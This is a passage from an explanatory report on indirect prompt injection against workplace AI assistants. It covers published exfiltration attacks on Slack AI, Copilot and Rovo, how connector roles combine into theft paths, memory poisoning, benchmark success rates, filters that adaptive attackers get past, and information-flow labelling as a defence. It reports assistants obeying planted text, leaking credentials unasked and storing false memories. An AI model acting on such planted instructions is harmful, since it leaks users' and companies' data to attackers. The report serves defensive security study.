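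Needing a workspace account makes the attack harder for a stranger, but it is little protection in a company with thousands of employees and contractors. Slack had also just begun to include uploaded files in Slack AI's answers. PromptArmor warned that an outsider might then need no account, because an employee could download a document containing planted instructions and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished testing before that change and did not try this attack.

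Insiders also get past software that looks for outside text mixed with internal data, which was the warning sign in EchoLeak. In the Slack AI attack, both the planted message and the stolen key came from inside. To detect the attack, software would have to check whether the person who wrote the message had access to the key.

An insider may not need an outside server to receive the data either. If the assistant can post messages or edit wiki pages, planted text could have it copy a confidential figure to a page the insider can already open. A control that monitors only data leaving the company would miss this. An insider is more likely to be discovered than a stranger, because the planted text normally has a name attached, but that does not deter someone using a stolen account.

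### Whether permission to read is enough

Slack's reply reflects an argument that other vendors also make, that an assistant is working as it should if it uses only text its user may read. Atlassian likewise emphasises that Rovo enforces existing access controls across Atlassian's own apps and more than 50 connectors. The argument has some merit. The attacks on Slack AI, Gemini Enterprise, Rovo and the GitHub server exposed only data that the victim's account could already reach, and an assistant that ignored everything written by other people would be of little use in a shared workspace.

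But permission to read a message doesn't settle what the message may cause. Every member of the Slack workspace was entitled to read the attacker's post, but that doesn't mean the post should determine what happened to a developer's private key. The Hacker News makes a similar point about Rovo. It accepts that a single account's broad reach is "the product working as intended", but observes that the person who holds the permissions never chose to send the data out.

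The vendors seem to partly accept this. Slack patched its product one day after calling the evidence insufficient, and Google reorganised two products in response to GeminiJack. Neither company would have needed to make these changes if its assistant had behaved as expected.

The vendors' argument is more convincing when the customer supplies the assistant. Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action", and it cannot control how another company's model treats the text of a ticket. The model's maker can fairly reply that it doesn't control who writes the tickets. The customer is left responsible for a combination that neither company designed, and probably knows the least about how it can fail. Atlassian can't make this argument about Rovo, because it provides the assistant, the ticket system and the tool that opens web addresses, and turns the assistant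 on by default.

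## How connectors combine: instructions from one source, data from another

In Cato's attack on Jira, the instructions, the data and the route back to the customer were all in one ticket system. Willison (2025) called this "the classic lethal trifecta exfiltration attack". When an assistant has several connectors, these can be in different services. An attacker who can write to one service may then be able to take data from another that they cannot access themselves.

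PromptArmor illustrates this with a company that connects its assistant to Confluence, where it can read internal wiki articles, and to Zendesk, where it can read and reply to support tickets. A customer plants instructions in a ticket. When the assistant processes the ticket, it looks up a confidential article and posts the contents in a reply that the customer can read.

The customer could not do this through either connector alone. With only Confluence connected, the customer can't get text to the assistant or receive anything back. With only Zendesk connected, the ticket might expose other customers' tickets but not the wiki. Someone who reviewed the connectors separately could easily approve both, since the Confluence connector can't change anything and the Zendesk connector does what a support tool has to do.

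### Three roles and the number of paths

A connector can play up to three roles in a data theft: a writable source, where an outsider can put text; a private store, which holds data worth stealing; and an outlet, through which the data can leave. In PromptArmor's example, Confluence is only a private store, while Zendesk plays all three roles. Zendesk counts as a private store because it holds other customers' tickets. The roles depend on how a company sets up each service. If guests can edit Confluence, for example, it is also a writable source.

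A complete path needs a writable source, a private store and an outlet, so an assistant with S writable sources, P private stores and O outlets has at most S × P × O paths. With three sources, four stores and two outlets, the maximum is 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. Connecting a read-only internal store that outsiders can't write to raises the maximum to 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. Connecting a ticket system that plays all three roles instead raises it to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. If every connector played all three roles, doubling the number of connectors would multiply the maximum by eight.

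This is an upper limit, because some combinations don't work in practice. A reply to a support ticket may reach only the customer who filed it, so it wouldn't help an attacker who planted text in a shared document. The assistant may also never use a given pair of connectors in the same task.

The formula's path count is more useful as a measure of how much a security team has to check than of how likely an attack is. An assistant with 60 paths is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to leak data as one with 24, because the likelihood also depends on how well the model resists planted instructions, whether anyone tries to attack it, and which actions need approval.

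With just one writable source and one outlet that work together, an attacker can expose every private store within the assistant's reach. In the assistant with 24 paths, a single planted document could expose all four stores. Additional sources and outlets give an attacker more ways to try, and a successful attack can take more data if the assistant can reach more private stores.

If any of the three numbers is zero, the product is zero too, which is Willison's point about removing one of the three conditions. The first outlet therefore matters more than the third. An assistant with three writable sources, four private stores and no outlet has no path for data theft, but adding one outlet creates twelve paths.

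Many assistants fill some of these roles before anyone adds a connector. PromptArmor points out that built-in web search is both a writable source and an outlet. In an assistant with web search, a read-only connector to a private wiki can complete the first path, even though the connector doesn't take in outsiders' text or send anything out.

### Outlets that don't look like outlets

It is easy to recognise an outlet in a tool called "send email". Many of the published attacks used something less obvious:

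| Outlet | How the data leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message or reply | The assistant sends text to an outsider | The Zendesk reply |
| Record that outsiders can read | The assistant writes to a public or shared page | The pull request in the GitHub attack |
| Web request | The assistant opens an address that contains the data | The file attack on Rovo |
| Image in an answer | The user's browser loads an address that contains the data | EchoLeak and GeminiJack |
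| Link in an answer | The user clicks an address that contains the data | The Slack AI attack |
| Saved file | A server processes the file and follows a link in it | ReLeak |
| Code | A program that the assistant runs contacts an outside server | ReLeak |
| Search query | The assistant sends the data to an outside service as a query | PromptArmor's warning about "read-only" tools |
| Sharing setting | The assistant gives an outsider access to a file | Sharing actions in PromptArmor's audit |

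Search queries can be overlooked as a way to leak data because a search changes nothing in the service it queries. Suppose an assistant uses an outside company directory to look up suppliers. If planted text leads it to search for a confidential project name, whoever runs the directory can read the name in the server's logs, even if the search returns nothing useful. A tool labeled "read-only" can therefore still send data outside the company, even though it won't alter records.

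Changing a sharing setting is different because the assistant doesn't have to send the data. It can create a link to a file or invite someone to it, and the attacker can open the file later. Software that searches the assistant's messages for confidential text would find nothing.

*RovoBlast* (2026), from the data-security vendor Varonis, adds link previews, logs and webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another), and warns about domains that a company already trusts. SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let data out even though the assistant itself could not reach the internet. The user's browser could load images from Microsoft's search engine Bing, and Bing would fetch an outside address on request.

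A company that believes its assistant has no outlet is therefore assuming it has identified everything that could carry data out, including features of services it doesn't run.

### Why checking each server separately is not enough

Tools offered through MCP can carry labels that describe their behaviour, such as whether they only read data or can contact outside systems. The labels help an assistant decide when to ask for approval, but each describes only one tool. A March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server". The risk of a tool that searches email, for example, depends on which other tools the assistant has. The post cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. Some proposed labels would help software detect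 when a session contains all three parts of an attack, though a dishonest server could mislabel its tools.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how the roles are spread across publicly available MCP servers. They collected 1,360 servers offering 12,230 tools and looked for tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model made a first selection from the tools' descriptions, and human reviewers checked it. The researchers then ran the 5,666 selected tools and confirmed that only 1,062 had these abilities.

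The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total. Most of these servers played a single role: 121 could only bring in outside text, 149 could only read private data, and 89 could only send data out. Seven played two roles, and just two played all three. (These figures add up to 368, two short of the stated total.)

A check for servers that could carry out a whole theft alone would therefore have flagged two out of 1,360. But a user can easily assemble the same abilities from several servers. Zhao and colleagues counted 128 servers that bring in outside text, 155 that read private data and 96 that send data out, with some servers counted in more than one role. That allows about 1.9 million ways to choose one server for each role. Nobody installs them all, but with so many possible combinations, the two all-purpose servers contribute little to the overall risk.

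To test whether such combinations worked, the researchers built ten chains, nine of them by randomly pairing tools from different servers. With the assistant set to run tools automatically, all but one of the chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts. The exception combined a web scraper, a project-planning board and a music catalogue. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model was less likely to combine tools that had little to do with each other, so some of the counted paths are much less practical than others. The results also depended on the model, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt in a separate test of one chain.

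The survey probably missed some risky servers. About 30% needed account credentials that the researchers could not easily obtain, and others would not run reliably. The survey also covered only servers that were easy to install, so the 27.2% figure may not hold for the connectors that large companies use.

A server can also play a role that its purpose does not suggest. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, looked for flaws in server code that let data pass unsafely in either direction. Text from a request can reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and a server can return internal data that it should have withheld or outside text that influences the model. In one known flaw, log entries returned by a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many computers, could influence a later tool call. Applications often log text that outsiders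 send them, although an administrator might think of logs as internal data.

Hou and colleagues scanned 15,452 repositories of MCP server code, and manual review confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 servers. This is fewer than 1% of the servers, though automated scanning can miss flaws. Even so, a company that relies only on a connector's description can misjudge the connector's role.

A tool's description becomes part of the model's context, so whoever controls the server can put instructions in it to try to influence how the model uses tools from other servers. A connector can therefore bring in untrusted content even if it never reads a document or message. Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public directories for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Among the servers they could analyse in detail, they found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable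 tool descriptions. They also found that attackers could take over some abandoned listings.

### Data can cross between services without an attacker

Some of the risk comes from how assistants ordinarily combine tools. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 147 tasks using eight trusted MCP servers and no planted instructions. They put fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then checked whether the assistant copied any of them elsewhere.

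Some tasks required the assistant to copy the credentials, for example when the user asked it to copy everything. In the more revealing tasks, the user asked only for something like a summary, a report or a script, which the assistant could have produced without the credentials. It copied them anyway in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs, depending on the model.

The route affected how often models copied credentials even more than the choice of model did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 copied no credentials on some kinds of route but copied them in 74.4% of runs on another. The copying was concentrated in tasks that moved information from a browser to local storage. Explicit instructions to protect credentials reduced the rate to as little as 0.3%, but worked less well with some models.

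Li and colleagues also counted cases where a credential moved from one file to another on the same system, so the leaks they counted did not necessarily reach outsiders. But a credential that the assistant copies into a report can later reach everyone who receives it. An attacker might not need to get the assistant to look for secrets if it already includes them in its ordinary work.

### Attacks that begin with a link

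In three attacks from 2026 discovered by Varonis (SearchLeak, CoSnitch and RovoBlast), the instructions came from a link rather than a connector. The link led to the assistant's own website and contained a request written by the attacker. When the victim clicked it, the request appeared in the assistant as though the victim had typed it.

The connected services determined how much the attacker could take, most clearly in the case of CoSnitch, which affected Microsoft's Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attacker could initially take only what the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, the attacker could also take emails, files and events. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2026.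 Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search of company data. One click could expose the victim's emails, calendar, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Copilot made images in its answers harmless only after it had finished writing. By then, the browser had already requested the image and sent the data through Bing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no evidence of misuse.

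The emails an attacker can reach could include login codes and password-reset links. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these often remain valid for several minutes, which may be long enough to get into another account. Connecting a mailbox to the assistant can therefore also put at risk services the user never connected.

RovoBlast had the widest reach of the three. Rovo listed Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and several other kinds of source when Varonis asked what it could read, although an assistant's account of its own access is not very reliable. The data could be sent out through Rovo's built-in web research agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that the agent could collect, transform and send the data in a single run, leaving records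 that resembled ordinary research. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

Keeping outsiders' text out of every connected source would not have stopped these links. Training models to trust a user's request over retrieved text is also a weaker defence against them, because the attacker's words arrive as the user's request. Each additional private store increases the possible loss from this kind of attack, even if only trusted employees can write to it.

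### Memory carries instructions between sessions

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones, so users don't have to repeat themselves. This memory can also preserve an attacker's instructions.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes planted text saved in an assistant's memory from text planted in an email or document. Text in an email or document affects the assistant only when a search retrieves it. Text saved in the memory features of ChatGPT or Gemini can enter every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. Other memory systems search for relevant entries first, so they work more like an ordinary retrieval source.

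Suppose an attacker sends an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. Without memory, the assistant might leak one invoice, but if it saves the preference, it may forward every later invoice too. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) use this example in *MemoryDojo* to explain why they tested attacks over many sessions. They gave an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna one piece of planted text in its first session and only ordinary tasks after that, so any later effect had to come through memory.

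Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. In 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. The range rose to 30%–71% when another model refined the planted text for each system. In four of the systems, planted text aimed at one kind of work, such as banking, also affected other kinds, such as travel planning.

The attack was weaker when the researchers loaded each system with about 50 harmless conversations before planting the text, which gave the assistant more entries to choose from when it searched its memory. The planted text then had no later effect in one system, Letta, but still affected 13% to 45% of runs in the other four. Long-time users may therefore be somewhat safer than the tests with an empty memory suggest, but they are still at risk.

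Models differ greatly in how often they save the text. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested documents designed to make an assistant save false information about its user. GPT-5.5 saved it in up to 99.8% of tests, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 tests aimed at an agent's later actions. When a later conversation retrieved a false memory, the assistants took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. Refusing to save the information was a much better defence than relying on the assistant to ignore it later.

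Memory also undermines the common practice of separating connectors by session. Suppose an employee uses the assistant on Monday to read three sources that outsiders can write to, with no private store connected, and on Tuesday with four private stores and two outlets, but no writable source. Neither session has a complete path. But if the assistant carries its memory from Monday to Tuesday, text from any of the three sources can influence work with all four stores, which restores the original 24 paths.

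Meta's Rule of Two could miss this if the employee applied it to each day's connectors separately. The employee would have to treat Tuesday's memory as untrusted content because the assistant had read outsiders' text on Monday. Disconnecting Monday's sources would not be enough, since the saved text would remain. CoSnitch included a flaw of this kind, in which a web page that Copilot summarised could plant instructions in Copilot's memory. According to Varonis, the instructions survived even if the victim changed their password, ended all sessions and re-enrolled their device.

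## How often models follow planted instructions, and how far filters help

A published exploit proves that an attack worked at least once against a particular product. To estimate how often such attacks work, researchers run many of them and report the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted. Rates published in 2026 range from below 1% to above 80%. Much of that variation comes from how testers chose the attacks and how many attempts they allowed.

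### AgentRedBench

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) is the test closest to everyday office use. It ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through 215 scenarios, using imitation versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Jira and Salesforce. In each scenario, the assistant finds planted text while carrying out a user's harmless request. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, both wrote the planted text and judged the results. If an attack failed, the model could revise the text using the judge's comments, for up to five attempts in all.

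The attacks exploit details that the user's request leaves unspecified. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. A planted note in the record gives a false address for such summaries. Because the user didn't give an address, the assistant can send the summary to the attacker without disobeying the user. Other attacks add a link to the assistant's answer or change the wording of a message the user requested.

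Attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios even against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the eight models. Success rates against the other seven ranged from 64% to 81% and were highest against Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

These rates are upper bounds because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku 4.5, and they counted partial successes in the final rates. Attacks had at least partly worked in 648 of the 1,731 candidate scenarios, or 37%. That isn't a fair estimate of Haiku's ordinary rate either, because many of the other candidates failed for technical reasons, such as referring to tools that didn't exist.

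Dingeto and Leeney put more weight on the ranking of the models than on the rates. But the scenarios were chosen because Haiku failed them, which will tend to make Haiku (79.5%) look worse relative to the other models. The Gemini models did about as badly, even though their failures played no part in choosing the scenarios.

Using Haiku as the judge probably didn't inflate the results. When GPT-5.4 rejudged 178 of the attempts, it agreed with Haiku 92% of the time on whether there was harm, and in most of the disagreements only GPT-5.4 flagged harm. Dingeto and Leeney keep the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders can't inspect them. Both work for StackOne, which provides integrations for AI agents, and they offer their own filter as a remedy, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious and solvable.

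Two kinds of attack succeeded in no more than 2% of cases on any model. In one, the user told the assistant to update only a ticket's description, and the planted instruction was to change another field too. In the other, the user had ruled out a particular tool, and the planted instruction was to use it. Specific requests evidently help, though few people will list everything they don't want an assistant to do.

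AgentRedBench also includes chained scenarios, in which text planted in one service is meant to trigger an action in another. Attacks on Haiku succeeded within three attempts in 34 of 50 scenarios (68%). The main text and one appendix report results for 50 scenarios, but another appendix counts 49 and defers the experiments to a later version. Even if the reported result is correct, the sample is small enough to be compatible with a true rate from 54% to 80%. Dingeto and Leeney tested only Haiku on these scenarios.

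### The same model in a different test

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents, which program and work with files by typing commands. It combined 40 tasks with 56 handwritten attacks, such as instructions to loosen file permissions or install an unsafe package. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded.

Haiku 4.5 followed the planted text in 8.4% of these runs, against 79.5% in AgentRedBench. Both figures are correct, but they measure different attacks. Nguyen and colleagues used fixed texts that mostly asked for something unrelated to the user's task, whereas the attacker in AgentRedBench tailored its text to each scenario and could revise it after a failure. A company would therefore mislead its customers by presenting either figure as Haiku's overall vulnerability.

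Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.2% in INFUSE, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the low rate as evidence of robustness.

OpenAI's GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs and finished the user's task in 94.3%. It often treated the attacker's request as another required step in the task. Someone who checked only whether the task was finished would rarely have noticed the attack.

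INFUSE records whether planted text reached the agent in a file, a log, an error message or elsewhere, but it reports success rates only by model, task and type of harm, so defenders can't tell which of these places is most dangerous. The rate differed greatly between tasks. It was 4.6% for an image-processing task and 51.6% for a technical-writing task. The most vulnerable tasks required the agent to look through existing material before acting. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this pattern only after picking out the tasks with high rates, so it only suggests a possible cause.

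Dingeto and Leeney give some rates by connector. GPT-5.4 followed the planted text in seven of nine GitHub scenarios, three of twelve Gmail scenarios and none of the nine scenarios for Asana, a task manager. With so few scenarios, a couple of unusual ones could change how the connectors rank. In the same breakdown, the rates for Gemini 3 Flash are too low to be consistent with its overall rate of 81%.

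The application a model runs in also affects how often it follows planted instructions. Nguyen and colleagues reran 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test program, using the same models in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Part of that drop may be due to agents doing poorly at tasks in general, since GPT-4o-mini finished the user's own task in at most about a fifth of these runs.

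### How many attempts the attacker gets

AI companies publish their own measurements of how often injections succeed in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

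Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed because a model's output varies from run to run. On 96 of the AgentRedBench scenarios, one attempt succeeded against Haiku 55% of the time. Repeating the identical text up to three times raised the rate to 69%, and letting the attacker revise it raised the rate to 77%, although the difference between 69% and 77% could be chance. An attacker who can send unlimited email can both repeat and revise the text.

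Later models resist these attacks better. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model in AgentRedBench, and Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is even more robust. The AgentRedBench rates therefore probably overstate how easily an attacker could steer the best current models.

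It is harder to say how much of that improvement carries over to a mailbox. Planted instructions never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding tests but succeeded most of the time when it controlled a screen, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of resistance in another.

### Whether more connectors raise the rate

Neither AgentRedBench nor INFUSE varies the number of connectors while holding everything else fixed. A test of this would give one model the same request and the same planted ticket, then add connectors one at a time. Comparing Haiku's 68% on chained scenarios with its 79.5% on the main set doesn't isolate the effect of adding connectors, because the scenarios differ and the attacker had three attempts in one case and five in the other.

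These two tests therefore don't establish how the success rate changes as an assistant gains connectors. An extra connector might raise the rate by giving attackers more tools to misuse, or it might leave the rate unchanged and only increase what a successful attack can take.

Researchers have also done little to measure attacks that unfold over several sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks accumulating across sessions. The MemoryDojo experiments on assistants' saved memories partly fill this gap.

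### Training models to rank their sources

One way to make models follow planted instructions less often is to train them to rank their sources, an approach OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". If instructions in a retrieved document conflict with the user's, the model should follow the user's.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models with versions called Meta-SecAlign, which were further trained to resist planted instructions. They ran each pair on the same 400 combinations of task and attack. The training reduced the attacks' success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% in the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the larger one.

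Dingeto and Leeney also attribute the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to training. That evidence is weaker, because the two models differ in more than their safety training and Haiku's failures determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

A developer who can't retrain a model can state the ranking in its instructions. Nguyen and colleagues told agents to follow only the user's task and repeated this reminder after every result. On a set of tasks chosen because they were especially vulnerable, the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. GPT-4o-mini completed more of its assigned tasks with the reminder, while Google's Gemma 3 12B completed 17 percentage points fewer.

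Ranking sources helps a model only when their instructions conflict, and the subtler attacks avoid conflict. In the customer record example, the user never gave an address, so the planted note didn't contradict anything. When the planted text conflicted with an explicit limit the user had set, the models almost always followed the user. One would expect this if training had taught the models to rank their sources but could not supply what the user had left unsaid.

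### Classifiers that scan tool results

Another approach is to keep the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it, like the classifier Microsoft uses for Copilot. The filter estimates how likely each tool result is to contain an attack, and the software withholds the result if the estimate is too high.

Dingeto and Leeney trained such a filter, AgentRedGuard, on 660 tool results with planted text and 3,070 without. It is tiny by the standards of language models and typically takes about 39 milliseconds per result on an ordinary processor. They then compared it with four older filters, using connectors that they had left out of its training:

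| Filter | Attacks detected, out of 133 | False alarms, out of 110 harmless results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 0 |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 13 | 15 |
| AgentRedGuard | 132 | 0 |

The older filters had a harder test than the table suggests. None had been trained on planted text in tool results, while AgentRedGuard was tested on attacks from the same benchmark that had supplied its training examples. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content in conversations, and WildGuard to detect attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, so neither is designed to catch a polite note with a new email address. Still, companies install general safety filters to try to stop injections, and these results suggest that such filters may miss nearly all of the subtle ones. In INFUSE, where the attacks were more obvious, Llama Guard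 lowered the success rate on the vulnerable tasks from 58% to 44%.

Dingeto and Leeney tested the AgentRedGuard filter on scenarios in which an attack had already worked, running the same planted text with the filter off and on. Across three models, the filter cut the attack success rate from 86–88% to about 11%. It also detected 86% to 90% of attacks written by models whose output was not in its training data, and 88% of the planted text in chained scenarios.

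The absence of false alarms in a sample of 110 harmless results is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. Even when an alarm is correct, if the software withholds a whole ticket because of one planted sentence, the assistant also loses the customer's real complaint. An attacker could exploit this to keep information from the user.

Whether a sentence is an attack can depend on what the user asked for, as Chang and colleagues argued, so Dingeto and Leeney tried showing the classifier the user's request alongside the tool result. This seemed to work perfectly until they paired harmless results with requests taken from the attack scenarios, and the classifier flagged 80% of these pairs. It had learned to recognise the requests that came with attacks in its training data, without comparing them with the results. When they removed that shortcut, the classifier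 ignored the request, and the released version judges only the tool result.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In the trial of AgentRedGuard, nobody rewrote the planted text to get past the filter, though a real attacker could. Dingeto and Leeney describe their filter as recognising recurring surface patterns, and they have published the model, so anyone can test wording against a private copy before sending it. The EchoLeak attack required getting an email past Microsoft's classifier, and the researchers succeeded.

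Most published defences share this weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers attacked a dozen of them with methods tuned to each one and defeated most, including several that had reported attack success rates near zero. OpenAI's 2026 red-teaming work with GPT-Red supports the same conclusion. A low rate against a fixed collection of attacks shows that a defence stops those attacks, but it is weak evidence that the defence will stop someone who studies it first.

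Filters are still worth having as one layer among several, because many attackers will reuse old text or won't investigate their target. Google describes its protection for Gemini as a combination of training to harden the model, classifiers that look for malicious instructions, and safeguards in the surrounding system. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

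### Attacks outside the laboratory

A laboratory rate is the chance that an attack works once someone has made it. It doesn't measure how often people make such attacks. Most public evidence on that comes from web pages, which researchers can search without anyone's permission.

Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues published the largest count so far of web pages with planted instructions in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly as they stood in October 2025, for known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Also searching internet-connected servers brought the total to 11,722 pages with about 15,400 separate instructions.

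Only 13 of these sought confidential data. The largest group, nearly 8,900, tried to make an AI system produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt it. Thousands of others told AI systems not to reuse a site's content or tried to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. In most cases the site's own operator had added the text, so much of it was a defense against AI companies' data collection.

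Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The models complied in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text and in about 1% when they received its underlying code. Small models reached 8% on plain text. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it. The code often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. Software that prepares documents for a search index commonly makes the same conversion, so a model may not get the clue when it reads from a retrieval source.

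The count is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses new wording and most languages other than English. Searches can also overcount. When Google searched public web pages, it found that many apparent attacks were research papers and articles about prompt injection. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as finding mostly experiments and pranks, with little sign of the advanced methods that researchers have published. But the number of cases Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

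The security company Forcepoint searched specifically for harmful cases, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten from live websites. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. These examples show that some people mean harm, but not how common such people are. Sewani told the magazine that the damage depends on what the AI system is allowed to do, and that a system that can only summarise pages is low-risk.

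Criminals appear to be preparing for more capable targets. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes closed forums where sellers advertise tools for indirect prompt injection, some of which use calendar invitations. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them, and Proofpoint sells protection against such threats. But if the tools work, their low price would let people carry out attacks they couldn't devise themselves.

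None of these searches covers the sources that connectors open. Researchers can't scan other people's mailboxes, tickets and shared drives for planted text, so the low numbers from the public web are a poor guide to how much those sources contain. The companies that run the assistants could look for it in their own records. Microsoft said after EchoLeak that no customers had been affected, but that statement covered only one flaw and didn't include how many attempts Microsoft's filters stop or miss in an ordinary month.

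## Labelling data by origin and tracking it through the assistant

An attacker can reword planted text until it passes a filter, but has much less control over the records of who sent an email or edited a page. An assistant's software can use these records, which are part of the text's provenance, to restrict what the text may affect, however harmless the wording looks. In this approach, called information-flow control, the software labels each piece of data, carries the labels over to anything the assistant makes from it, and checks them before the assistant acts.

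### Two labels and how they combine

An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data, in the simplest version as either "trusted" or "untrusted". A confidentiality label records who may read the data, often as a list of people. An assistant needs both because a salary sheet from a reliable source may still be dangerous to reveal, and a stranger's email may be dangerous to obey even if it contains no secrets.

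In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning worked out how to combine such labels by arranging them in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI assistants. Under it, anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read the result.

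Suppose a stranger emails Ana, Ben and Chloe a question about pay, and Ben asks an assistant to deal with it. The assistant reads the email and opens a salary sheet that Ben, Chloe and Dev may read. Anything it writes from the two sources has these permitted readers:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

The stranger can also read the email but isn't on the salary sheet's list, so adding the stranger to the first set would not change the result. The combined data is also untrusted because the email is.

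Before the assistant sends a message, software compares the recipients with the permitted readers, without needing to interpret the message. A message to Chloe passes this check, but a reply to the stranger fails, as does a message to Ana, who received the original email but isn't allowed to see the salaries.

The stranger's email could still lead the assistant to send Chloe a false payment request. To prevent that, Costa and colleagues add an integrity rule that lets the assistant take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Enforcing both rules gives the strongest protection but also blocks a useful message to Chloe.

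Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a looser policy for posting in its chat service Teams. The software allows a post if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise it asks the user and names the people who would gain access. Ben could deliberately share a figure with Ana as long as nothing untrusted was in the context. The policy would not stop the false payment request to Chloe, since she is allowed to read everything in it.

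The same check catches accidental leaks. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an assistant to answer some emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. Only Alex is allowed to read a reply that draws on both emails, so the assistant can't on its own send it to Marco. Labels would also have stopped Invariant Labs' attack through a public GitHub issue, because the assistant would have been trying to post publicly while its context contained untrusted text and private code.

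### Where the labels come from

Connected services already hold much of the information needed to label data. An email's sender and recipients are its known readers, and sender authentication helps establish which domain it came from. A document's sharing settings show who may read it, and its edit history shows who has written in it.

GitHub has published a detailed scheme for agents that work on code repositories. GitHub's documentation sorts content into five levels:

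| Level | Content at this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its code |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from outside contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no established relationship to the project |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the project has blocked |

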